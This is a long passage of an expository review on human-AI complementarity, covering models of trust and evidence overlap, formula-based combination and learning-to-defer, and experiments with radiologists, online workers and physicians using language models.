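| 0.9 | 1.0 | 76.0% | 76.6% | 76.6% | pair |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 77.1% | 76.9% | 77.1% | AI |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 65.1% | 77.5% | 77.6% | pair |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 76.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% | pair |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 86.8% | 86.6% | 87.2% | AI |

Two boundaries separate the region where the AI harms the person's performance, the region where the pair does best, and the region where the AI does better alone. Squaring the expression inside Φ and comparing the result with τH/2 for the person alone, or τA/2 for the AI alone, gives these boundaries.

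The pair beats the person when (τH + τA)² > τH(τH + τA + 2λτA). Multiplying out and cancelling leaves

τA > (2λ − 1)τH.

If the person already has less than half of the AI's cues, even a very weak AI helps. At λ = 0.9, the AI needs a capability of at least 0.8 to help.

The pair beats the AI when (τH + τA)² > τA(τH + τA + 2λτA), which reduces to τH² + τHτA − 2λτA² > 0, or

τA < τH(1 + √(1 + 8λ)) / (4λ).

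With τH = 1, this upper limit is 1.07 at λ = 0.9 and 2.37 at λ = 0.3. When overlap is high, the pair is therefore best only in a narrow range, from 0.8 to 1.07.

Improving a weak AI can make the pair less accurate. At λ = 0.9, increasing the AI's capability, τA, from 0.1 to 0.3 raises its own accuracy from 58.8% to 65.1% but lowers the pair's from 75.4% to 75.1%, because the improvement mostly adds evidence that the person counts twice. The pair's accuracy is lowest when τA is about 0.29 and rises beyond that point.

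With full trust and even starting odds, however, ignoring overlap leaves a person at most about 1.4 percentage points below their unaided accuracy, whatever the capabilities and overlap. When the person and the AI are equally capable, ignoring overlap makes the person overconfident but doesn't change their yes-or-no answers, because a rational person would also weigh the two equally.

Kong and colleagues also conclude that automation is inevitable as AI improves, since the upper limit is finite whenever there is any overlap. That follows only if the AI can keep gaining evidence. The February paper allows for cues that an AI can't obtain, such as something a doctor notices at the bedside. If the person has 30% of everything the AI could learn, plus private evidence worth more than about 12% of that pool, then even an AI that has learned everything available to it won't beat the pair.

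### Why some distrust can help

A person who is unaware of the overlap can still give the AI the right weight if they happen to distrust it by the right amount. Their best level of trust equals the rational weight given above, which is only 0.14 when λ = 0.9 and τA = 0.3. Even halving their trust raises the pair's performance from 75.1% to 75.8%. In Kong and colleagues' breakdown of the shortfall from rational performance, correlation neglect then lowers performance by 0.97 points and distrust raises it by 0.74.

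Distrust helps in this way only when the AI is weaker than the person. When they are equally capable, the best level of trust is 1, and with a stronger AI it is higher. At λ = 0.3 and τA = 2.5, someone who ignores overlap should give the AI's evidence 2.8 times its face value, because they overcount their own evidence. Distrust also makes it easier for the AI alone to outperform the pair. At λ = 0.3 and τA = 2, a fully trusting person reaches 85.0%, compared with the AI's 84.1%, while one who halves the AI's weight reaches 83.5%. An organisation that warns all its staff to be sceptical of AI will therefore help some and hurt others.

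### When the answer is a number

The February paper applies the same ideas to estimating a number, such as the price of a house, where ignoring the overlap between the person's evidence and the AI's does more harm. The person has to combine both with background knowledge about what is typical. Counting the shared evidence twice makes them overconfident, so their estimate moves too far from the typical value.

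Suppose all three sources are equally precise and λ is 0.85. The person alone and the AI alone each have an expected squared error of 0.50. A rational person with the AI's advice would reduce this to 0.48, but one who ignores the overlap ends up at 0.52. That is 0.04 worse than the rational person and 0.02 worse than working without the advice. In this example, once λ passes 0.75, a person who ignores the overlap can't do better than both the person alone and the AI alone at any level of AI capability.

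MIT's press release on WebWire, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, reports that when neglect and overlap are both high, the pair does worse than either member would alone. That can happen with numerical estimates and with yes-or-no questions where one answer is more likely from the start. It can't happen in the main November model, because there the advice harms the person only if the AI is the weaker of the two, and the AI outperforms the pair only if it is the stronger.

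### The radiologists who ignored overlap

The assumption that people neglect overlap rests in part on an experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. For each possible condition, they gave a probability that it was present and said whether it called for treatment or follow-up. Sometimes they saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI, CheXpert, was a 2019 program trained on 224,316 X-rays. It did not use clinical histories, so radiologists who saw them had evidence that it lacked.

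The experiment had three versions. In one, 159 radiologists assessed different patients under each of the four conditions. In another, 33 radiologists assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between assessments so that they would forget the earlier ones. The remaining 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The last two versions let the researchers compare each radiologist's judgement of the same patient with and without the AI's advice.

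Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers treated the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer. "Accuracy" in this study therefore means agreement with their average judgement.

By this standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it, was 0.85. A formula that combined the radiologists' unaided judgements with the AI's reached 0.88, so combining the two could improve on the AI alone. Yet showing radiologists the AI's predictions did not significantly improve their average accuracy, whereas showing them clinical histories did, reducing the average error by 4%.

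The AI's advice moved the radiologists' probabilities about 18% closer to its own. The advice helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when the AI was unsure. It also helped radiologists who were unsure themselves, but harmed those who were already confident that the condition was absent. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Offering some of the radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

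Agarwal and colleagues then found that these results best fitted a model in which radiologists make two errors. They give the AI too little weight relative to their own evidence, and they treat its evidence as independent of theirs. The researchers prove that underweighting alone can't do harm. A person who underweights good advice adjusts their judgement in the right direction but not far enough, so any decision they change is one that a rational person would also have changed. Treating the AI's evidence as independent can do harm, however. For example, a radiologist may see a faint shadow on an X-ray and rightly dismiss it. If the AI then gives a 40% probability of disease because of the same shadow, she may take this as new evidence.

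Given these errors, the researchers calculate that a hospital should send most cases either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI without a radiologist. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, they should see the AI's predictions for many more patients. The recommendation depends on how radiologists currently use those predictions, and the participants had seen only 50 examples of the AI's output before they began. Agarwal and colleagues first released the study in 2023, when its AI was already several years old, so the finding about how people combine evidence is probably the one that will last.

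### The test on ChatBench

Kong and colleagues estimated their model's parameters from ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker used one of two older language models, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The analysis covers 2,199 answers by 315 workers who first answered alone, then talked to the AI and answered again.

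| | Pair | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 79.5% | 78.7% |

Across both models, assistance raised workers' accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%. GPT-4o alone was clearly more accurate than workers using it, while for Llama the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Workers responded to correct advice in much the same way whichever model gave it, and the same was true of wrong advice. The difference in the models' accuracy explains about 93% of the difference in how much they improved workers' accuracy.

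Kong and colleagues estimate trust at 0.285, meaning that workers gave the AI about a quarter of the weight that a rational person would. This makes workers seem more dismissive of the AI than they were, since they followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements. The researchers measured the strength of the AI's evidence by having it answer each question up to 50 times and counting how often it was right, but workers didn't have this information, since each saw only one conversation. The estimate is also based on how closely workers' final accuracy followed the AI's, so workers lowered it when they sensibly rejected a wrong answer.

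In a simulation, whenever a worker and the AI disagreed, the researchers replaced the worker's choice with the answer more likely to be right, based on the worker's confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, this rule chose the AI's answer in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy by 2.6 points, nearly to the level of the AI alone. With Llama, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, apparently because the workers could read Llama's reasoning and used it to spot mistakes that the rule missed.

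The data are much less informative about awareness. One estimation method gives 0.32 and another gives 1, the highest possible value. Both estimates are inconsistent with the assumption, used to derive the boundaries above, that workers ignored overlap completely. Estimates of overlap also vary by method. The researchers' preferred method gives 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, with much higher overlap in maths (0.20) than in moral reasoning (about zero). The other method gives 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama, which reverses their order.

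ChatBench doesn't test the claim that a weak AI can do harm. At the level of trust the researchers found, harm would require an overlap above 0.86, far higher than any of their estimates. They also assigned each AI to a region by comparing measured accuracies instead of predicting them from the formula, and they applied a model built for two options to questions with four. The regions are best read as an account of how harm can arise. Anyone using the boundaries to decide where to deploy an AI would first have to measure overlap in their own setting.

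### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues split a pair's losses without making assumptions about cues. They call the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom reliance loss, and the loss from following it in the wrong cases discrimination loss. They measure both against the gap between the better member alone and a perfectly rational chooser, which is 12 points in the earlier example of 100 cases. The person in that example who scored 78 had only discrimination loss. Another person who followed the AI in only 10 of the 32 disagreements, and was right to do so each time, would score 82. The 10 points separating them from a perfect chooser would all be reliance loss.

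To separate the two in real data, the researchers calculate how well a rational person would do if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the participant did. Anything the participant loses beyond that is discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way:

- In a 2019 study by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational chooser would have gained very little from their judgements. The experiment could hardly have shown complementarity, whatever the participants did.
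- In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because they led people to overrely on the AI. People did follow it too often, but this cost them very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.
- In a 2021 study by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had lower reliance loss but slightly higher discrimination loss.

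The main analysis in effect gives the rational chooser hindsight about which answer was right in each case, which no participant could have had. This exaggerates discrimination loss, but the researchers report that their conclusions hold in a stricter version that groups similar cases.

Kong and colleagues present trust as the cause of reliance loss and awareness as the cause of discrimination loss, but the match is only approximate. In their model, a person who ignores overlap loses nothing on yes-or-no questions if the AI is as capable as the person. Yet people in the law school experiment had a large discrimination loss, even though their AI was about as accurate as they were. They may have been unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, and the model has no parameter for that.

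## Studies that combine human and machine judgements by formula

People lose much of the possible gain from AI advice by weighing it badly, so some researchers use a formula instead. The person and the machine each judge the case without access to the other's answer, and the formula then combines the two answers or picks one. Such studies are much older than modern AI and began with psychologists who asked whether the human judgement was worth including at all.

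### Clinical and statistical prediction

Meehl's book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared two ways of predicting how a patient, student or prisoner will turn out. A clinician reads the file and forms an overall judgement, while a formula fitted to past cases adds up the same sort of facts with fixed weights. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and the formula did at least as well in nearly all of them. In one, a formula predicted the results of shock therapy much better than psychiatric staff did. Its inputs were often vague impressions of the kind staff formed every day, so its advantage lay in how it combined them.

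The psychologist Gordon Allport had objected that we can't infer anything about an individual from group statistics. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he argued, it doesn't follow that this particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. Meehl replied that someone who has to make many such predictions will make fewer mistakes by following the frequencies, unless they know something that sets the individual apart.

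In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons of clinicians and formulas from medicine and psychology in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33–47% of studies and the clinician in 6–16%, and the two performed about equally in the rest. More experienced clinicians did no better against the formula, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person. But simple rules for diagnosing disease have rarely beaten doctors in direct comparisons, and the differences mostly reflect how each balances false alarms against missed diagnoses.

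Meehl's example of the man with the broken leg suggests a compromise in which clinicians see the formula's prediction and can override it when they know better. When researchers tried this, clinicians usually did worse than the formula alone because they saw too many exceptions. Suppose a formula is right in 800 of 1,000 cases with two possible outcomes, and 10 of its 200 errors are true broken-leg cases. A clinician spots all 10 but also overrides the formula in 40 other cases for irrelevant reasons. The formula was right in about 32 of those 40, so the clinician corrects 18 errors but introduces 32, making 14 more errors than the formula alone.

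This clinician fails Campagner and colleagues' test of human correction because only 18 of the 50 overrides are right. Most files contain something unusual, but it seldom determines the outcome the way a broken leg does, and clinicians often don't find out whether an override was right.

### Combining answers with Bayes' rule

A formula can also use the human judgement as one more piece of evidence. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, combine a model's probabilities with the single label a person chooses. For each possible label, they multiply the model's probability by how often the person gives their chosen answer when that label is correct.

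Suppose a model gives a blurred photograph a 50% chance of showing a bear, 40% a dog and 10% something else, and the person says "dog". In past cases, this person said "dog" for 80% of dogs, 10% of bears and 5% of other things. Multiplying the model's probabilities by these rates gives 0.32 for dog, 0.05 for bear and 0.005 for the rest. Dividing 0.32 by the total gives a combined probability of 85% for dog. If the model were badly overconfident and gave 98% to bear and 2% to dog, the same calculation would give bear 86%. The model's probabilities therefore have to be calibrated first, or the person will rarely change the result.

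*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) tested a fuller version on distorted photographs of animals and everyday objects in 16 categories. The data included the outputs of five image classifiers and about 29,000 classifications by 145 people, who also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The statistical model assumes that the person and the machine each have a hidden score for every category, which tends to be highest for the correct one, and that their scores are partly correlated. It estimates these relationships from cases with known answers, then calculates the most probable category for a new image.

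The hybrid of a person and a classifier did better than either alone, and better than two people or two classifiers combined. The comparison with same-type pairs is useful because adding almost any second opinion can help. Steyvers and colleagues found that the person and the machine need not be equally accurate for the hybrid to do better, as long as the gap in their accuracy stays within a limit set by the correlation of their scores.

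A simplified case with yes-or-no questions shows where such limits come from. Let each party's score have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of μ in the direction of the true answer, so that its accuracy alone is Φ(μ). If the scores have correlation ρ, the best weighted combination has accuracy Φ(μC), where

μC² = (μH² + μA² − 2ρμHμA) / (1 − ρ²).

The table applies this to an AI that is right 80% of the time.

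| Partner added to the AI | Correlation of scores | Accuracy of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Second AI, right 80% of the time | 0.8 | 81.2% |
| Person, right 75% | 0.3 | 82.9% |
| Person, right 70% | 0.3 | 81.3% |
| Person, right 65% | 0.3 | 80.3% |
| Person, right 75% | 0.6 | 80.7% |

At a correlation of 0.3, a person who is right 70% of the time is as useful a partner as a second, more accurate AI. The person adds nothing when μH = ρμA, which happens at about 60% accuracy if the correlation is 0.3 and 69% if it is 0.6. These figures assume the formula uses the best possible weights, which in practice someone has to estimate from past cases.

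*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) replaces the Bayesian model with a simpler logistic regression, which can combine judgements from any number of partners. In a test, language models predicted the results of neuroscience experiments better than human experts did, but adding the experts' judgements still improved the predictions.

### Physicians and language models

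Medical diagnoses are harder to combine by formula because there is no fixed list of answers to choose from. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined diagnoses from physicians and language models for 2,133 written case descriptions. Physicians had supplied 40,762 ranked lists of possible diagnoses, and five language models, including GPT-4, produced lists for the same cases. The researchers matched differently worded diagnoses to standard medical codes, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" counted as one answer, and then pooled the lists by weighted voting.

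The five models together outperformed 85% of the physicians. Groups that combined physicians and models were more accurate than individual physicians, groups of physicians, individual models and groups of models. When the models missed the correct diagnosis, physicians often had it on their lists. Adding even one model to a group of physicians improved its accuracy. All five models are now old, and stronger models leave fewer errors for physicians to correct. The cases were short texts with the relevant facts already selected, so the physicians couldn't contribute anything they might have noticed by examining the patient.

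### Deferral as a trained rule

Pooling requires a human judgement on every case, whereas deferral requires one only on the cases sent to a person. In the usual method, an algorithm trains two components on past cases for which it has the right answer and the person's answer. The predictor answers cases, and the rejector decides which ones to hand over. They share a single loss:

loss = average over cases of [ 1(h(x) ≠ y) if r(x) = 0, or 1(m ≠ y) if r(x) = 1 ].

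Here x is the case, y the right answer, h(x) the predictor's answer and m the person's answer. The rejector's output r(x) is 1 if the case goes to the person, and 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The loss is the team's error rate. It is lowest when the rejector sends the person exactly those cases that the person is more likely than the predictor to get right. For example, if the predictor's best answer to a case has a 60% chance of being right and people get 71% of similar cases right, the case should go to a person.

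An algorithm can't easily minimise a count of errors, because small changes to the model usually leave the count unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, therefore treat "hand over" as one more possible answer and minimise a smooth substitute for each training case:

−log p(y | x) − 1(m = y) log p(hand over | x).

The first term rewards the model for assigning probability to the right answer, and the second rewards it for assigning probability to handing the case over, but only if the person got that case right. Training both components together also lets a small predictor specialise, since its errors on cases that go to people do not affect the final decision.

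Finding the best pair of components can still be computationally hard. Mozannar and colleagues proved in 2023 that the problem is NP-hard even for simple linear models, and even when some pair would make no errors, so no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time as the problem grows. Campagner and colleagues cite a related hardness result by De Toni and colleagues for systems that narrow a person's choice to a short list of answers. Both results describe worst cases. Exact methods work for moderately sized problems, and approximate methods often work well enough.

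Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) used clinical records to test CoDoC, a system that learns which ranges of an existing diagnostic AI's scores to leave to clinicians. On past records from a British breast screening programme, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers with arbitration, at the same rate of missed cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of five commercial AI systems. These figures estimate what would have happened, since CoDoC was not used in any patient's care.

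### Google DeepMind's rating study

Deferral can also work with a rule that needs no training and relies on the AI's own confidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested such a rule at Google DeepMind for checking whether sentences written by its Gemini models were factually accurate. Their AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and took the share of runs that agreed with the most common verdict as its confidence. Separately, 475 online workers rated the same 1,918 sentences, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. More careful human raters had supplied the reference answers.

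The rule used the AI's verdict if the AI's confidence was above 0.62 and the workers' majority vote otherwise. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | Workers right | Rule uses | Rule right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 1,513 (92%) | 1,346 (82%) | AI | 1,513 |
| 0.62 or below | 280 | 169 (60.5%) | 200 (71.3%) | workers | 200 |
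| All | 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,546 (80.6%) | | 1,713 (89.3%) |

The workers' accuracy also fell on the low-confidence sentences, but by much less than the AI's. That difference produced the whole gain of about 30 sentences. The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold because it gave among the best results on these same sentences, which makes the rule look slightly better than it is. However, a range of other thresholds also beat the AI. At the workers' average speed, rating the 280 sentences took about 60 hours, or two hours for each error avoided.

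Jain and colleagues then tested whether AI assistance could help people judge the cases the AI was unsure about. They gave separate groups of workers different parts of the AI's output. Search results with selected quotations raised individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. Accuracy rose when the AI's verdict, which these workers did not see, was right, and did not fall when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but misled people when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

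When there were enough evidence-assisted ratings for a majority vote, the rule's overall accuracy reached 91.3%. The comparison figure of 89.3% used ratings from the first wave of the study, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. In a later wave with the same pool of workers, individuals working without assistance were 82.7% accurate on the full set, up from 75.1%, and the rule reached 90.3% using unassisted ratings. By then, showing the evidence made no significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

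### Why the gain often fails to appear

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, write that complementarity is well documented whenever a formula combines independent judgements, in contrast to experiments with live advice. Two larger tests from the same year suggest that combining judgements this way does not always produce complementarity.

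Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested GPT-5-mini and more than 420 online workers on questions about science, long documents, factual claims and deception. On 952 test questions, the workers' majority vote was right 49.9% of the time and the AI 68.9%. The researchers tried several rules for routing questions to the workers, such as doing so when the AI's confidence was low, or only when the workers' confidence was also high. The best rules reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the AI alone, but the study was far too small to distinguish this gain from chance.

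There was little to gain from combining the judgements, since people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions these were. On the deception tasks, it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. In the DeepMind study, people had done better than the AI where it was least confident. In this study, on the 122 test questions with the lowest AI confidence, unassisted people were right 28.4% of the time and the AI 37.7%. An AI can be unsure about a question because it is hard for everyone. Experts might have done better than online workers on the science questions.

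*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-model pairing. The potential gain was larger here, since choosing the better source for each case would have added more than ten points. Yet even with the best routing rule for each combination, picked in hindsight, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Routing depends on how well confidence measures rank right answers above wrong ones. The models' stated confidence did this correctly 68–73% of the time, and agreement within the human committee did so 64% of the time, where 50% is chance. Recalibrating the confidence made the stated percentages more accurate overall but did not reliably improve the ranking.

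The same study shows that a formula can't fully restore the independence of people's judgements once they have seen a model's suggestions. On questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong, unassisted committees were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for committees that had seen three candidate answers from Sonnet. The routing rule already used the model's answer on most of the questions the model got right, so routing removed most of the benefit of assistance on those questions. Some of the harm remained on questions it got wrong. The groups were not randomly assigned, so part of the difference may have other causes.

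### When people see only the hard cases

In the CoDoC records and the first wave of the DeepMind study, people judged a mix of easy and hard cases, and researchers worked out afterwards which of those judgements a rule would have used. In daily use, the rule would send people only the hard cases. A radiologist who no longer reads ordinary scans may gradually become worse at recognising them. Disease would also be present in a larger share of her cases, which could change how readily she diagnoses it. Estimating the rule's performance from past records means assuming that neither change affects her accuracy.

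What people are told about a case that an AI hands over can change how they judge it. In an experiment with wildlife photographs, Bondi and colleagues (2022) varied what people learned about the cases an AI had passed to them. People were significantly more accurate when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction. An organisation therefore has to test its handover message as well as the rule that decides which cases to hand over.

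Once a deferral system is in use, it also stops recording human answers to the cases that the AI keeps, although it was built using such answers. The organisation therefore cannot tell whether people have become better at those cases, as DeepMind's workers did with practice. It could find out by sending people a random sample of the cases on which the AI is confident, but this would take up some of the time that deferral saves.

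Studies of this design also leave out responsibility for the result. DeepMind's workers faced no consequences if a majority vote was wrong, and the physicians in the diagnosis study never had to treat anyone based on a pooled list. In a hospital, a formula could override the judgement of a physician who would then have to explain the diagnosis to the patient. Physicians in that position might reject the result or order another test, and neither option exists in a dataset of finished answers.

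## Experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

In most workplaces, a person sees the AI's output and decides what to do with it, rather than having a formula combine answers that the two gave separately. Only experiments can show how well this works. The most useful ones compare how people do a task alone, how the AI does it alone, and how people do it with the AI's help.

### The average result

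Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments that each compared people, AI and the two together, from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes because many had several conditions. Some measured accuracy and others error or quality, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups, with a correction for small samples.

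People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23).

| Experiments | Pair against the better of the two (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
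| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something open-ended | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People gained more from using the AI when it was better than they were (0.74) than when it was worse (0.46), so the second and third rows don't mean that a strong AI made people worse. The 0.46 is measured against people working alone, because they were the better of the two in that case. The 0.74 gain was not enough to bring people up to the AI's own level.

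The results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular application. About 85% of the effect sizes come from decisions between fixed options and only about 10% from creative tasks. The analysis also leaves out tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone, where working together might help most. The baseline may also be slightly too high, because it is the higher of two measured scores, and sometimes that score was higher by luck.

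### Bird photographs and hotel reviews

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. They illustrate this with the contrast described earlier between fake hotel reviews and bird photographs. The published averages don't show how often people and the AI were wrong about the same item, so the last three rows below are estimates that assume their errors were independent.

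| | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People with AI | 69% | 90% |
| Items that only one of the two would get right | 48% | 36% |
| Share of those items the pair got right | 60% | 86% |
| Share needed to equal the better of the two | 69% | 61% |

The estimates also assume that pairs kept every answer that both members had right and never corrected one that both had wrong. On these assumptions, the bird pairs had a lower threshold to meet, but they also chose much better between the two answers.

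This may depend less on people's skill than on how easily they could check the advice. Someone who doubts the AI's label for a photograph of a bird can look at the photograph again, but a hotel review contains little that would show whether its author stayed there. Two tasks are too few to tell these explanations apart.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

Most participants in these experiments had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies and recorded what participants could have learned. The typical study had a single session with no practice, and the median number of trials was 30. In only 10 of the 74 studies were participants ever told the right answer after a case (outcome feedback).

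The researchers then compared studies with and without feedback, and looked separately at those in which the AI explained its answers.

| Condition | Effect sizes | Pair against the better of the two (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

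The loss with explanations alone is clear, but the gain with both explanations and feedback could be zero or negative. The evidence that feedback makes a difference when the AI explains itself is somewhat better (0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94). Feedback made no detectable difference without explanations.

A plausible reason is that people who never see the right answer can judge an explanation only by how convincing it sounds. With feedback, they can learn which sorts of explanation often come with mistakes. But none of the 74 studies compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, and the ten that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked the other study characteristics one at a time and found that the direction of the results held, but still call for experiments that vary feedback directly. The phrase "understudied but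 promising" in their paper's title fits the evidence better than "crucial", the word used in an earlier version.

In three studies with data on individual trials, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to side with a more accurate AI when they had useful signals to learn from. That could make a pair as accurate as the AI, but to do better, people would also have to learn when the AI is wrong. Jain and colleagues call complementarity "a moving target" because people can also learn the task itself, as the raters in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study did until the AI's help no longer improved their accuracy.

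Researchers can easily give feedback in a laboratory because they already have the answers. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out, and Berger and colleagues warn that late or unreliable feedback obstructs learning. They also consider it an open question whether their results apply to language models, according to the idw press release *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026). A chatbot could tailor explanations to each user, but the user would still need to find out the right answer.

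### Physicians with language models

Most of the AI in those 74 studies was not generative. Several trials have since tested physicians who used language models, and three of them also scored the model alone. All three used versions of GPT-4, which is now very old.

| Task and dates | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, late 2023 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
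| Patient management, November 2023 to April 2024 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis with a customised GPT-4, December 2024 to January 2025 | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |

The first row comes from Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual resources, such as medical reference sites and Google, and half could also use GPT-4. After adjustment, the groups differed by 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, points out that this result rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

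GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either group. The physicians may have written poor prompts or rejected good suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test either explanation. The researchers had refined their own prompt before scoring the model alone, whereas the physicians had to write theirs as they went.

These percentages are the share of the 19 possible points earned, not the share of diagnoses that were right. Only 4 points were for the final diagnosis and the next steps. The other 15 were for naming plausible diagnoses and listing the evidence for and against each one. A language model produces such lists easily, so the scoring may exaggerate its advantage as a diagnostician.

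In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) reused the same cases and scoring with 70 other clinicians. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently, then state where it agreed and disagreed with the clinician and criticise each proposed diagnosis. One group of clinicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the other gave their own first and then revised it.

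Both groups scored significantly higher than clinicians without AI. The AI alone had the highest average, 87% (the 90% in the paper's abstract is its median, 89.5%, rounded), but the difference from the assisted clinicians was not statistically significant. The researchers scored only 30 of the AI's answers, so this is weak evidence that the two were equal. The trial shows augmentation but no sign of complementarity, since the assisted clinicians did not outscore the AI alone.

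Everett and colleagues credit the improvement over the first trial to how they designed the collaboration. Scores without AI were almost the same in both trials, which supports their explanation. But only 8 of the 50 physicians in the first trial reported using this kind of AI at least weekly, compared with 27 of the 70 in the second, so experience with AI may account for part of the improvement. The 75% baseline came from the first answers of the clinicians who saw the AI second. No group revised its answers without AI, so some of these clinicians' later gain could have come from taking another look at the case.

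The order of work had effects that do not appear in the overall scores. On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second. Among those who saw it second, the score on these items rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

The AI was also less independent when it went second, even though it had been instructed to disregard the clinician's answers. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, its list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, and in 3% when it had not. A designer who asks the clinician to answer first to protect human judgement therefore has to keep those answers from the AI until it has finished its own analysis.

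*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports a trial of patient management in which 92 physicians made decisions about tests and treatment as they received information about each patient in stages. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher after adjustment and spent about two more minutes on each case. They also wrote longer answers, which tended to earn more points, and wrong statements lost no points. Adjusting for answer length reduced the gain to 3.7 points. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the physicians who used it, so the result was again augmentation without complementarity.

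Specialised models may help more where few physicians have the relevant knowledge. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, recruited 84 physicians from 28 hospitals, of whom 76 completed the trial. Physicians given a model trained on rare diseases were 21 points more accurate than those who could only search the internet. This comparison can show only augmentation, meaning that physicians do better with the model than without it, because it does not include the model working alone.

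Even helpful AI advice leaves many errors uncorrected. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who began with a wrong diagnosis corrected it after AI help in 35–47% of cases, depending on the physician. Every senior physician corrected more errors than they introduced.

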